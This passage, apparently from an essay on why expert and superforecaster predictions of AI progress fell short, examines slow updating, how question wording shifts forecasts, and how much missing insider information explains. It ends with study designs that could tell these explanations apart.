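Answers to LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact on society by 2040 changed less. The question used a scale on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of everyone who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The outcome isn't known yet, so we can't say whether these revisions were too small.

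FutureSearch's comparison of forecasts contains a more direct sign of slow updating. Its author admits to feeling able to predict the direction of the next revision, which suggests that the current forecast is out of date. But five of the forecasters in the comparison moved their dates later during 2025, and only Todd moved his earlier. That is hard to explain if they were all still catching up with evidence of fast progress.

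In 2022, superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts did. By the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the median expert did. Superforecasters had presumably not gained access to unreleased models in the meantime, so they must have changed their minds mostly because of public evidence.

### The wording of questions

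Small differences in wording can change AI forecasts by more than any plausible inside information would. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

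LEAP had a different problem with its scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each scenario was the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which they first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that the two are different. For example, one expert might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both expect 23% on average, but only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose the rapid scenario.

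The institute revised its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents had no option for less progress. A co-author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

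The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26%, higher than the expert panel's 23%, although the public expected slower progress than the panel did on most other questions. This is another sign that the question did not measure expectations of progress very well. The gap between the panel's answer and the lab leaders' forecasts is therefore weak evidence of what the panel was missing.

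The question's wording may also have lowered the forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many experts with low forecasts thought this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. They may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than when a proof would be found. But this can't explain why the panel underestimated scores on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, which don't depend on a committee's decision.

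### How much insiders explain

Missing insiders probably account for a good part of the error when the decisive result already exists and the question closes within months, as with METR's time horizon. They account for much less of the error in forecasts made years ahead, because nobody had seen the Olympiad result in 2022 or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025. Company staff may have known about promising research, but several outsiders got close using public trends, which suggests that shared caution was the larger problem.

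Lab leaders' optimism is weak evidence that missing insiders explain the errors, because a leader with no private information would still have reason to predict fast progress when raising money. Their failed forecasts also show that a pool of insiders could make the opposite error and overestimate progress. The AI Digest forecasters would have done worse if they had adopted Amodei's and Musk's timelines for 2025.

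### Comparisons that could settle it

Comparing lab staff with professors can't isolate the effect of inside information, because the two groups also differ in age, training, pay and the opinions of their colleagues. A better study would compare two groups at the same company, one that has seen an unreleased model's results and one that hasn't. Both groups and a group of outsiders would submit sealed forecasts on the same day, on questions that close in one month, one year and five years.

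| Explanation | What the organisers would find |
|---|---|
| Missing insiders | Staff who have seen the results do better than their colleagues, mainly on questions that close soon |
| Shared caution | All three groups are too low, especially on distant questions |
| Slow updating | Forecasts keep rising for months after the company publishes the results |
| Question wording | Forecasts change when the organisers vary the wording at random |
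| Leaders' incentives | Leaders predict slower progress in confidential, scored forecasts than in public |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For instance, if staff who had seen the results made more accurate forecasts that were still too low, both missing information and caution would have contributed to the errors.

Organisers who can't get a company's help can ask outsiders to imagine the evidence that insiders might have. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they gave 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared once both groups imagined the same result, so they may have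 disagreed mainly about what tests would show, rather than what the results would mean.

The same study found a disagreement that evidence of this kind would not resolve. Superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme social upheavals below 0.5%, while experts put each above 18%. Supposing that AI progress had tripled in speed did not close the gap. The study had so few participants that these figures are only suggestive, but a larger panel could use the method on any question where insiders may know more.

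LEAP may already have the data for another test, because its spring survey was open from April 20 to May 11 and METR published the Mythos result on May 8. The institute could compare the forecasts submitted before and after the result was published. If the later ones were around 6 or 8 hours, the missing result explains most of the low median. If people who knew that the record was already 3.1 hours still forecast 4 hours, caution explains more of it. Few people may have answered in the last three days, and late respondents may differ from early ones, so it would be better to ask everyone again the next time a lab publishes a surprising result.
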